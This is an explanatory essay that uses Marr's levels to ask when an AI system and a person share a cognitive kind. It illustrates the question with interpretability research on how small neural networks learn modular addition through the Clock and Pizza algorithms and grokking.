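# Which of Marr's levels decides whether an AI system and a person share a cognitive kind

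## What are Marr's levels, and what is a cognitive kind?

Marr's levels are three ways of describing a system that processes information, such as a brain or a computer. The British neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980) developed them in the 1970s while studying vision, and cognitive scientists still use them. The computational level covers which function the system computes and why that function suits its task. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the procedure that works on them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

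A pocket calculator, a neural network and a ten-year-old can all add 37 and 25. Applying Marr's scheme to them raises the question of what must match for them to have the same ability, in a sense useful to a psychologist: the sums, the method, the parts, or something else. Arithmetic is a good test case because researchers have examined networks that add and found that they use sines and cosines, which is apparently not how people add.

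### The cash register

Marr explained the levels using a supermarket cash register in "The Philosophy and the Approach", the opening chapter of his posthumous book *Vision* (1982).

What the register does is add. Addition is a function, a rule that assigns a single number to each pair of numbers, so that (3, 4) goes to 7. Its properties hold however anyone writes the numbers and whatever machine does the work: 3 + 4 equals 4 + 3 in Roman numerals as much as in binary. That covers only half of the computational level, though. The other half is why the register adds the prices when it could, say, multiply them. Marr's answer was that shoppers' intuitions about a fair bill already pick out the operation. He gave four:

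1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something alone.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
4. If you buy an item and return it for a refund, you have spent nothing.

Each rule corresponds to a property of addition (zero, commutativity, associativity, inverses), and Marr called it a theorem that the four together define the operation. Strictly, they do not, because addition on a twelve-hour clock face, where 7 + 8 comes to 3, also obeys all four. Adding 12 changes nothing, order and grouping make no difference, and 5 undoes 7. Excluding clock addition requires a further rule, such as one saying that an extra item with a positive price always raises the total. The error does not undermine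 Marr's larger point and may even support it. A till that added like a clock would agree with an ordinary till on every bill under twelve dollars, and only the task, adding up money or telling the time, makes one of these functions right and the other wrong. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend a reading of Marr along these lines, in which the computational level includes the system's environment, against readings that include only the function.

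The "why" can also affect behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) starts its computational-level account of a language model from the model's training objective, which is to predict the next piece of a text. It describes a test by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. How often a number appears in writing is relevant to predicting text but not to counting.

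How the register adds is a separate matter. It needs a representation, which for Marr means a formal scheme that makes certain information explicit. The Arabic numeral 37 makes explicit how the number breaks down into powers of ten, and the binary numeral 100101 does the same for powers of two. The Roman numeral XXXVII does neither, which is one reason arithmetic in Roman numerals is so laborious. The register also needs an algorithm that suits the representation. The usual algorithm for adding Arabic numerals, such as 37 and 25, starts from the right. Adding 7 and 5 gives 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. Adding 3, 2 and the carried 1 gives 6, so the answer is 62. Marr noted that cash registers, both mechanical and electronic, mostly work this way.

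The last level is the physical parts that carry out the steps. An electronic cash register uses wires and transistors, and a mechanical one can use gears. A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying where necessary, may be following the same algorithm with a brain and a pencil.

### One function, many methods

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice open at each. His working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) gives the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. A digital computer can calculate it step by step with a procedure called the fast Fourier transform, while a laser and some photographic plates can do it all at once by optics, so different algorithms can compute the same function. (The paper had four levels, since Marr then separated mechanisms such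 as adders and memories from the transistors or neurons that make them up.) One algorithm can also run on very different devices. For example, two engineers used Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to build a machine that follows a standard procedure for never losing at noughts and crosses.

The gap between function and algorithm matters in psychology as well as engineering. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms, based on the same computational theory, for how people get depth from the slightly different images in their two eyes. Experiments on human perception counted against the first algorithm and gave the second some support. Marr's general explanation was that different algorithms fail in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or given too little information. Researchers can therefore use errors to tell apart algorithms that give the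 same correct answers.

Philosophers use the term multiple realisation for cases where different lower-level means produce the same higher-level state or capacity. Richard Cooper and David Peebles, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, apply the idea to each of Marr's levels and the one beneath it, so an algorithm can realise a function and a circuit can realise an algorithm. In the philosophy of mind, the idea first concerned physical differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses probably all feel pain although their nervous systems share no single type of physical state. If so, pain cannot be identical to any one type of brain state.

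Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, defines multiple realisation as one cognitive kind having more than one *relevantly different* physical realiser. The capacity must therefore be the same while the physical means differ, and a case can easily look like multiple realisation without meeting both conditions. Polger gives the example of ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see to some extent, which looked like vision by other means. Sceptics replied that the capacity was not quite the same, because the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that the means were not quite different, because their hearing cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex.

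Under this definition, anyone who calls a network and a person two realisations of a single capacity for addition already assumes that they share that capacity. Multiple realisation therefore can't be the reason for grouping them together, and we need some other criterion to decide when two systems belong to the same kind.

### What a kind is for

A kind is a category that lets us infer things about some members from what we know about others. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts dogs and hurricanes with "round and green things". If we learn something about a few dogs, we can make decent guesses about the next one, but nothing further follows from the fact that Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls are all round and green. On the account Khalidi favours, members of a kind need only share a loose cluster of causally connected properties, not a defining essence.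 Artefacts can also form kinds, so a network could belong to one even though people built it.

A cognitive kind is a category of mental capacities or states that are alike enough for the same explanations and predictions to apply to them. Memory, for example, may be two kinds. Recalling your last birthday party uses episodic memory, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France uses semantic memory. Some philosophers hold that each of these is a kind but that memory as a whole is not. If they are right, a finding about how people recall parties might not apply to how they remember capitals.

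Systems that can add may not form a cognitive kind. A test of sums shows that a system gives correct answers, but that alone might be no better a basis for a category than being round and green. For adders to form a kind, systems that pass the test should also tend to share other features, such as the errors they make, which problems are hard for them, how they learn or what they can do next.

### The question and its candidate answers

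Suppose, then, that two systems match at one of Marr's levels and differ below it. Do they share a cognitive kind?

One answer is that a match at the computational level is enough. A child and a network that adds with sines would then have the same capacity if both compute the same function and that function suits their tasks for the same reason. The second condition is far from trivial for a system trained to predict text. Another answer is that the algorithm must match as well. The child would then share a kind with the cash register that carries digits, but not with the network. A third view requires a match in a description finer than the function and coarser than the full algorithm. For example, a decimal register and a binary computer can both add column by column with a carry, in different numerals, and it is not obvious whether they use the same algorithm. A stricter view requires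 the implementation to match, so that a capacity belongs to a kind partly because of the neural tissue that produces it. On the strictest version, no silicon device shares a kind with a person. Finally, it may be that no single level decides, because the right one depends on the capacity or on what one wants to explain.

Marr's levels are those at which a machine "must be understood", and complete understanding takes all three. He was not classifying anything, so he did not choose among them. He ranked the computational level highest because he thought the nature of a perceptual computation depends more on the problem than on the hardware, and he compared studying only neurons to studying bird flight by studying only feathers. But he meant this as advice about how to find an explanation. Zoe Drayson, in *Marr's Levels and Ontology*, points out that most people read the levels as tools for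 analysis, and that using them to say what cognition consists of is a bold further step. Muhammad Ali Khalidi explicitly takes that step in *Cognitive Kinds* (2023), where he places cognition at the computational level.

Classifying cognitive kinds by level needs an argument, which could start from the definition of a kind. If kinds are categories that support explanations, then the level at which the shared explanations hold arguably determines the kind. But Marr's own examples are explained at different levels. The physical mechanism of the eye explains the afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb. Explaining the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, requires mentioning the two three-dimensional shapes it could depict. So anyone who classifies by level has to say which explanations count, even if the levels separate cleanly, which is itself in doubt.

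### Looking inside a network

Applying any of these criteria below the computational level requires some knowledge of how a neural network works inside. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. The units form layers, and the activations of one layer feed the next. In a finished network, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

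The network's weights start out more or less random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and slightly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. Nobody writes the procedure that results. Ku and colleagues compare someone studying a language model to a psychologist, who also has to infer an algorithm that no one designed.

Writers differ about how Marr's levels apply to neural networks. Ku and colleagues put the learned representations and procedures at the algorithmic level and the units and weights at the implementation level. Cooper and Peebles, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, report another scheme, which puts the network's architecture and learning procedure at the algorithmic level and software and chips at the implementation level. When comparing how people and networks add, the relevant algorithm is the one the network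 has learned to use for addition. The separate training algorithm that adjusted its weights would matter for comparing how people and networks learn.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network has learned by examining its internals. Much of their work is a search for features, which are patterns in the network's internal activity that represent some property of the input. A feature seldom corresponds to a single neuron. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

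A pattern in a network's activity can correlate with a property without the network using that pattern, so researchers test for use by changing the internal activity and observing the effect on the output. They may set an activation to zero, replace it with its average, or replace it with the activation that a different input produced. Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate the last method on a network that recognises sounds. They gave it a recording of rain but replaced the activity in its first block with the activity that the sound of a vacuum cleaner had produced there. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. The same swap in the second or third block also changed the answer.

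This establishes that activity in those early blocks drives the answer. It reveals little about how, because a swap that large carries over most of the network's information about the sound, however that information is encoded. To support a claim about an algorithm, an intervention has to change one proposed feature and produce the particular change in output that the proposed algorithm predicts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly argues that an interpretation of any feature is scientifically useful only together with a causal test, and that the test is evidence only for the range of inputs it was run on.

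## How does a small neural network do modular addition with sines and cosines?

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number, called the modulus, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. The task is simple enough that researchers have worked out in unusual detail how some trained networks do it. Neel Nanda first described the method in a 2022 blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues then gave the full analysis in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023).

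Their network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind today's language models. They trained it to add two numbers between 0 and 112 modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 minus 113). The network takes in the two numbers and an equals sign and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The highest-scoring answer is its choice. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 follows 4 or that 0 follows 112, so the network can learn the order of the numbers only from the training examples.

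There are 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113). Nanda and colleagues used 30% of them, about 3,800, for training and kept the rest for testing. They trained the network for 40,000 epochs, or passes through all the training sums. They also used weight decay, which keeps shrinking every weight towards zero, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the error enough.

The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low for thousands of epochs before rising to nearly 100% after around 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI first reported it in 2022. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

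### Adding angles

The method is easiest to see on a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is a turn of 30°. Adding 9 and 5 means turning 270° and then another 150°. The total is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. So 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. Subtracting 12 needs no separate step, because a full turn ends where it began.

With a modulus of 113, each number is about 3.19° further round the circle than the last, so 55 is at 175.2° and 71 is at 226.2°. These angles add up to 401.4°, or 41.4° after removing a full turn, which is the position of 13.

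A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. These are Fourier features: they encode a number by the sine and cosine of an angle. The numbers can also go round the circle more than once. At frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, where 2π is a full turn in radians, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go round k times. Writing w for 2πk/113, the procedure has four steps:

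1. The first layer of weights, the embedding, turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for each of a few frequencies.
2. The middle of the network combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, following two formulas from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.
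4. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies, and the total is the score of c.

Step 3 is easy for a network because each output stands for one fixed candidate c, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) can be fixed weights. Step 2 is harder because it requires multiplying two quantities that both change with the input, and ordinary neurons only add up weighted inputs.

For 55 + 71 at k = 1, the cosine and sine of 55's angle are −0.997 and 0.083, and those of 71's angle are −0.692 and −0.722. The first formula gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750, and the second gives (0.083)(−0.692) + (−0.997)(−0.722) = 0.662. These are the cosine and sine of 41.4°. The network compares this direction with the directions of all 113 candidates, without ever carrying a digit or producing the number 126.

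Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication. It has since become known as the Clock algorithm.

### Why one frequency is not enough

In exact arithmetic, a single frequency would be enough, because only the right answer scores 1. But at k = 1, the candidate 14 is only 3.19° from 13 and scores 0.998. The network exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so the ratio of two candidates' probabilities depends on the gap between their scores, which here is only 0.0015. To make 13 a hundred times as probable as 14, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. That would take very large weights, which weight decay discourages.

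Choosing another single frequency only moves the problem. At k = 14, a candidate eight places from the right answer is 8 × 14 = 112 steps round a circle of 113, and it also scores 0.998. But frequencies differ in which wrong answers they nearly accept, so adding several together leaves only the right answer with a high score from all of them. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the scores for 55 + 71 come out as follows:

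| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The immediate neighbour, which was nearly tied at k = 1, is now far behind. The closest rivals are the candidates 16 places away on either side, 29 and 110, and they score about half as much as 13. Multiplying the scores by 2 is now enough to make 13 a hundred times as probable as either. (The real network did not weight its frequencies equally. 42 and 52 counted for nearly half as much again as the other three.)

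Networks that start from different random weights end up with different sets of frequencies, so there is nothing special about these five. There are 56 different frequencies available, because k and 113 − k give the same cosines. Of four other networks with the same design, one used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53.

### The evidence from inside the network

A network doesn't necessarily use a set of formulas just because they would produce the right answers, so Nanda and colleagues first looked for the waves in the weights. In the Fourier transform of the embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had any appreciable size. Five of the six also mattered later in the network. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, reproduced the weights leading from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores with a residual of less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size.

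Next they checked whether the neurons supply the right inputs to those output weights. Under the Clock algorithm, the activity that feeds the cosine at k = 14 should be cos(wa)cos(wb) minus sin(wa)sin(wb), in equal amounts. The measured amounts were 44.6 and 43.6. Across the ten waves, the cosine or sine of the total angle explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation in the relevant activity. The network gives each candidate in each sum a final score, making about 1.4 million scores in all. A formula with only five adjustable numbers, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in these scores.

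A good fit could still be a by-product of some other procedure, so the interventions are stronger evidence. Their effects appear in the loss, a measure of error that is near zero when the network gives the right answer a probability near 1. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, while the trained network's test loss was 0.00000024.

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably.
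- Removing everything except the five frequencies *lowered* it by 70%.
- Keeping only the neuron activity that feeds the ten output waves halved the loss. Removing just that activity raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing.

The second result is the strongest evidence for the Clock algorithm, which implies that everything outside the five frequencies is noise. If the network had relied on anything else, removing it should have made performance worse.

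The evidence is weakest for step 2, the multiplication. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can form products because it multiplies a changing attention weight by changing content. Two of the network's four heads did this, at frequencies 35 and 52, while the other two mostly strengthened the existing features. The neurons presumably formed the remaining products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85% of the activity, and substituting the formula for the real activity raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 neurons fitted less well, and Nanda has since written that some details of the model remained unclear. The evidence for which features the network uses is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how it combines them. This matters because a network can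 combine the same features differently, as in the Pizza algorithm.

The features appear in many networks. Nanda and colleagues found variants of the procedure in every network they trained with weight decay that generalised, including two-layer transformers and networks for the moduli 53 and 109. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used a modulus of 97 and found that five frequencies accounted for 98.5% of the energy in a transformer's embedding, against about 75% in simpler networks without attention. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric formulas in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

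### From memorising to calculating

Knowing the final procedure allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it earlier in training, at a time when the network still failed the test. They used two measures. One was the error on the training sums after removing the five frequencies, which shows how far the network depends on them. The other was the error with only the five frequencies left in, which shows how well they work by themselves. Training fell into three phases:

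1. **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network came to answer the training sums correctly, and did so without relying on the five frequencies.
2. **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to the training answers, and the frequencies by themselves began to work better. Ordinary accuracy showed none of this, since it stayed perfect on the training sums and poor on the test.
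3. **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution, and the test error suddenly dropped.

The sudden jump in performance thus came at the end of a gradual change. For most of the second phase, the network had a partly working method for adding, but the memorised material outweighed the method's results.

The phases also bear on Marr's levels. The network gave the same answers to the 3,800 or so training sums at epoch 1,400 and at epoch 14,000, so a test on those sums alone would have shown no difference. But the early network was close to a lookup table, which stores answers instead of computing them, while the later one calculated. Beckmann and Queloz treat this kind of shift, from memorised facts to a compact circuit that connects them, as the mark of what they call principled understanding. Whether or not "understanding" is the right word,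 the change was real, and it meant that only the later network could do new sums.

Training replaces the memorised answers with waves because storing thousands of answers takes larger weights overall than representing a few waves, and weight decay favours smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a version of this explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete. Their account predicted two new training effects, which experiments confirmed. Generalisation also depends on the amount of training data. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on 60% or more of the sums generalised without delay, while those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

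Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions, but *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) points out that grokking can happen without any such pressure if the training set is large enough. With somewhat less data, grokking sometimes starts and then stops because rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic wipe out the training signal.

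### Neurons as voters

Nanda and colleagues only partly explained how ordinary neurons carry out the multiplication and why training produces waves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using a simpler network with no attention and just one layer of 512 neurons between input and output. The modulus was 23. In most experiments they trained the network on all 529 possible sums, so there were no unseen sums to generalise to and the waves came out more cleanly.

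After training, each neuron had a single frequency, w. Its input weight for the number x followed the wave cos(wx + φ), where the phase φ is the amount by which the wave is shifted. Its output weight for candidate answer j followed cos(wj + 2φ), which has the same frequency and twice the phase.

To add x and y, the neuron first adds the two input weights, cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ). This is a sum of cosines, and the Clock algorithm needs products. The neuron's activation rule supplies them. He and colleagues' theory uses squaring as the rule, and squaring a sum creates a product, just as (p + q)² contains 2pq. Multiplying the square by the output weight and simplifying gives the neuron's contribution to the score of j, up to a constant factor:

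cos²(w(x − y)/2) × [cos(w(x + y − j)) + 2cos(wj + 2φ) + cos(w(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is the one from the Clock algorithm, and it is largest when j is the right answer. The other two are noise that depends on φ, which differs from neuron to neuron, so a single neuron may contribute most to a wrong answer. But the phases of the neurons at each frequency are spread evenly round the circle, so when the network adds up their contributions, the noise cancels and the first term remains. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among biased voters.

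The real network used the common rule that turns negative totals into zero, whereas the theory assumes squaring. To check that the theory still applied, He and colleagues swapped the rule after training, without changing any weights. The network still got every sum right with squaring, or with a rule that drops the minus sign from negative totals. With a rule that passes the total on unchanged, accuracy fell to 4.1%, about what guessing among 23 answers would give, and cubing did no better. This fits the theory well, because the common rule equals half the total plus half the total with any minus sign dropped. The first half cancels across neurons, as the noise does, and the second serves the same purpose as squaring.

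The vote is imperfect because of the factor in front of the brackets. This factor depends on the difference between x and y and has no counterpart in the Clock algorithm. It is the same for every neuron at a given frequency, so no spread of phases can cancel it, and it gives extra support to two wrong answers, x + x and y + y. For an idealised network that uses all 11 available frequencies equally, He and colleagues work through 3 + 7 modulo 23. The right answer, 10, scores 10.5. The doubles, 6 and 14, score 4.75 each, and every other answer scores −1. The right answer still wins, but the wrong answers' scores follow a different pattern from the one that adding angles alone would produce. Whether such a network still runs the Clock algorithm is part of the dispute over the Pizza algorithm.

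### How training picks the waves

Before training, a neuron's weights are small and random. Any list of 23 weights can be written as a constant plus a mixture of waves at the 11 frequencies, so every frequency is present at the start, each with its own strength and phase. He and colleagues derived how each one grows. Writing α for the strength of a frequency in the input weights, β for its strength in the output weights, and D for the gap between the output phase and twice the input phase, the growth rates early in training are approximately:

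- for α: 2 × 23 × αβ × cos(D)
- for β: 23 × α² × cos(D)

A frequency therefore grows faster the stronger it already is and the closer D is to zero, and training also pushes D towards zero. Within each neuron, the frequency that starts with the best combination of strength and phase outgrows the others. He and colleagues call this a lottery because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. This explains why each neuron ends up with one frequency, and why hundreds of neurons together cover all 11. It may also help to explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks ended up with different frequencies from different starting weights, although those networks were transformers, which the theory does not cover.

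In modular addition, the frequencies compete without interfering with one another, because multiplying waves of two different frequencies and adding the results over all 23 numbers gives exactly zero. The proofs assume squaring, very small starting weights and training on every sum. In experiments with the common rule instead of squaring, the same pattern appeared, with some leakage into multiples of the winning frequency.

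He and colleagues' network also grokked when they held back a quarter of the sums and used weight decay. When it finished memorising the training sums, at about step 2,200, it got roughly 70% of the test sums right, but only because it treats x + y and y + x identically. It could answer a test sum if the training set contained the same sum in reverse order, and it failed on sums that were new in both orders. Its neurons already showed a rough version of their final waves, mixed with remnants of other frequencies. Weight decay then removed the remnants, and accuracy on the new sums rose.

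This differs somewhat from Nanda and colleagues' account, in which the memorising network did not yet use its final frequencies. The two networks have different designs, and a wave can be present in the weights before the answers depend on it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives evidence of this from networks trained on so many wrong answers that they could not generalise, with an accuracy of 0.40%. Idealised networks with clean waves, built using the phases found in those networks' weights, had an accuracy of 95.8%. This suggests that, at least in networks of that type, grokking refines a method that is already there.

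Why the waves appear is less settled. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that training need not find waves just because they can represent modular addition, and criticises earlier theory for presupposing that waves are relevant by breaking the weights into them from the outset. The analysis by He and colleagues starts the same way, but the objection has limited force against it, since any set of weights can be broken into waves, and it is a substantive result that one wave then outgrows the rest. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* instead tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training sums. If that works, the sines and cosines come from the structure of the task as much as from the network, because numbers that wrap round already form a circle.

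## Do networks that learn modular addition all use the same algorithm?

Nanda and colleagues found variants of the Clock algorithm in all their networks that generalised, which suggested that training would always lead to that algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then reported a counterexample in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Both got every sum right and placed the numbers on circles, but only one seemed to add angles.

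One network used ordinary attention, which calculates for each sum how much weight to give each position. In the other, Zhong and colleagues fixed these weights at the same value for every sum. The Clock requires multiplying features of one number by features of the other. Ordinary attention can do this, but fixed attention can only add them, so the second network had to learn a different algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza algorithm.

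### From angles to midpoints

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of two numbers on a circle to get another point on the circle. The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 12 and 5 all lie in the direction of the hour hand at half past two. The other pairs that add up to 5 modulo 12 (6 and 11, 7 and 10, 8 and 9) have midpoints in the opposite direction. All six midpoints therefore lie on one line through the centre, and every possible answer has its own line. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

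With w for 2πk/59, as before, the procedure at frequency k has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into points on a circle, exactly as in the Clock algorithm.
2. The network averages the two points. The midpoint lies at half the total angle, w(a + b)/2, or directly opposite. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it depends on how far apart the two numbers are.
3. The neurons double the midpoint's angle, which makes the two opposite slices coincide. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
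4. The output weights compare the resulting direction with each candidate c, as in the Clock algorithm. The score of c is roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 1 + 4 on the clock face, the midpoint is at (0.183, 0.683). Subtracting the absolute value of the second coordinate from that of the first gives −0.5, the new cosine. Doing the same after turning the circle by 45° gives 0.259, the new sine. The point with these coordinates is at 152.6°, and the nearest hour is 5, at 150°. No step multiplies one number's coordinates by the other's. Ordinary neurons can easily produce absolute values, since the outputs of two neurons with opposite weights, each turning negative totals into zero, sum to an absolute value.

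The method fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all fall at the centre of the clock face, but the answers are 8, 10 and 12. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and their midpoints are so near the centre that a little noise can change the direction. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one of its circles, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while the Clock network got 100%.

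### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measurements that don't require analyzing a network by hand. One measures how similarly an answer's score responds to a small change in either number's embedding. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses should be the same. The Clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings together, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity was 99.4% in the network with fixed attention and 33.4% in the one with ordinary attention.

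The other measurement, distance irrelevance, uses the score a network gives the right answer. In the Pizza algorithm, this score depends on the difference between the two numbers being added, so pairs with the same difference should have similar scores. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the scores among such pairs, divided by the spread among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

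Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks with little ordinary attention learned the Pizza algorithm and those with a lot learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp switch in between. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock, presumably because a wider layer of neurons can do more of the computation by itself. Some networks near the boundary may have been hybrids, using the Clock for some circles and the Pizza for others.

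Many networks used neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and about one in ten of the deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later work.

A formula's fit to a network's scores is a poor guide to the network's algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scores that followed the Pizza formula exactly, and the Clock formula still explained 81% of their variation. The Pizza formula also explained 81% of the variation in scores generated from the Clock formula.

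### Neurons as rectangles

Zhong and colleagues had run the Pizza network's neurons on every possible input and established that they double the angle, but this left open how they do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that the neurons together carry out numerical integration, which means estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles.

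The curve is cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), with negative values replaced by zero, multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ), as φ runs once round the circle. The area under it is exactly ⅔ × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score for c apart from the constant. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase sets the rectangle's position along the curve, its response to a + b and its output weight for c set the height, and the overall size of its weights sets the width. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum of the rectangles differed from the true area by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They trained 151 networks, of which 100 had neurons regular enough for the full check. In those 100, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

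The vote among neurons that He and colleagues describe is much the same kind of sum. Their network also makes the Clock and Pizza algorithms harder to distinguish, because it worked equally well with squaring or absolute values as its activation rule. Zhong and colleagues had characterised the Clock by its need for multiplication, of which squaring is a case, and the Pizza by its need for absolute values. If the operation determines which algorithm a network uses, then swapping the activation rule changed this network's algorithm without changing any of its weights.

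Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the final scores of their supposed Pizza network, while the Pizza formula explained only 86%. This is because most neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. That wave favours the right answer most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. The network therefore follows the Pizza algorithm's steps but corrects for this weakness, which makes its scores similar to the Clock's.

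This weakens part of the original case for the Clock, the close fit between Nanda and colleagues' formula and their network's scores. A network that averages points and then corrects the result can fit such a formula just as well.

### One algorithm for all of them?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

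The exact theorem is a very old way of replacing one large calculation with several small ones. Take 45 + 56 modulo 91. Since 91 is 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common factor, it is enough to add the remainders:

- Modulo 7, the numbers are 3 and 0, so the answer is one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on.
- Modulo 13, they are 6 and 4, so the answer is one of 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.

Only 10 is on both lists, which is correct because 45 + 56 is 101, or 10 modulo 91. Mathematicians call each list a coset, a set of numbers that all leave the same remainder when divided by a given number.

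Waves can do this too. With a modulus of 91, a wave at frequency 13 repeats every seven numbers, so it has the same value at 3, 10, 17 and every other number in the first list. A wave at frequency 7 does the same for the second list. A network with waves at these two frequencies could apply the theorem exactly.

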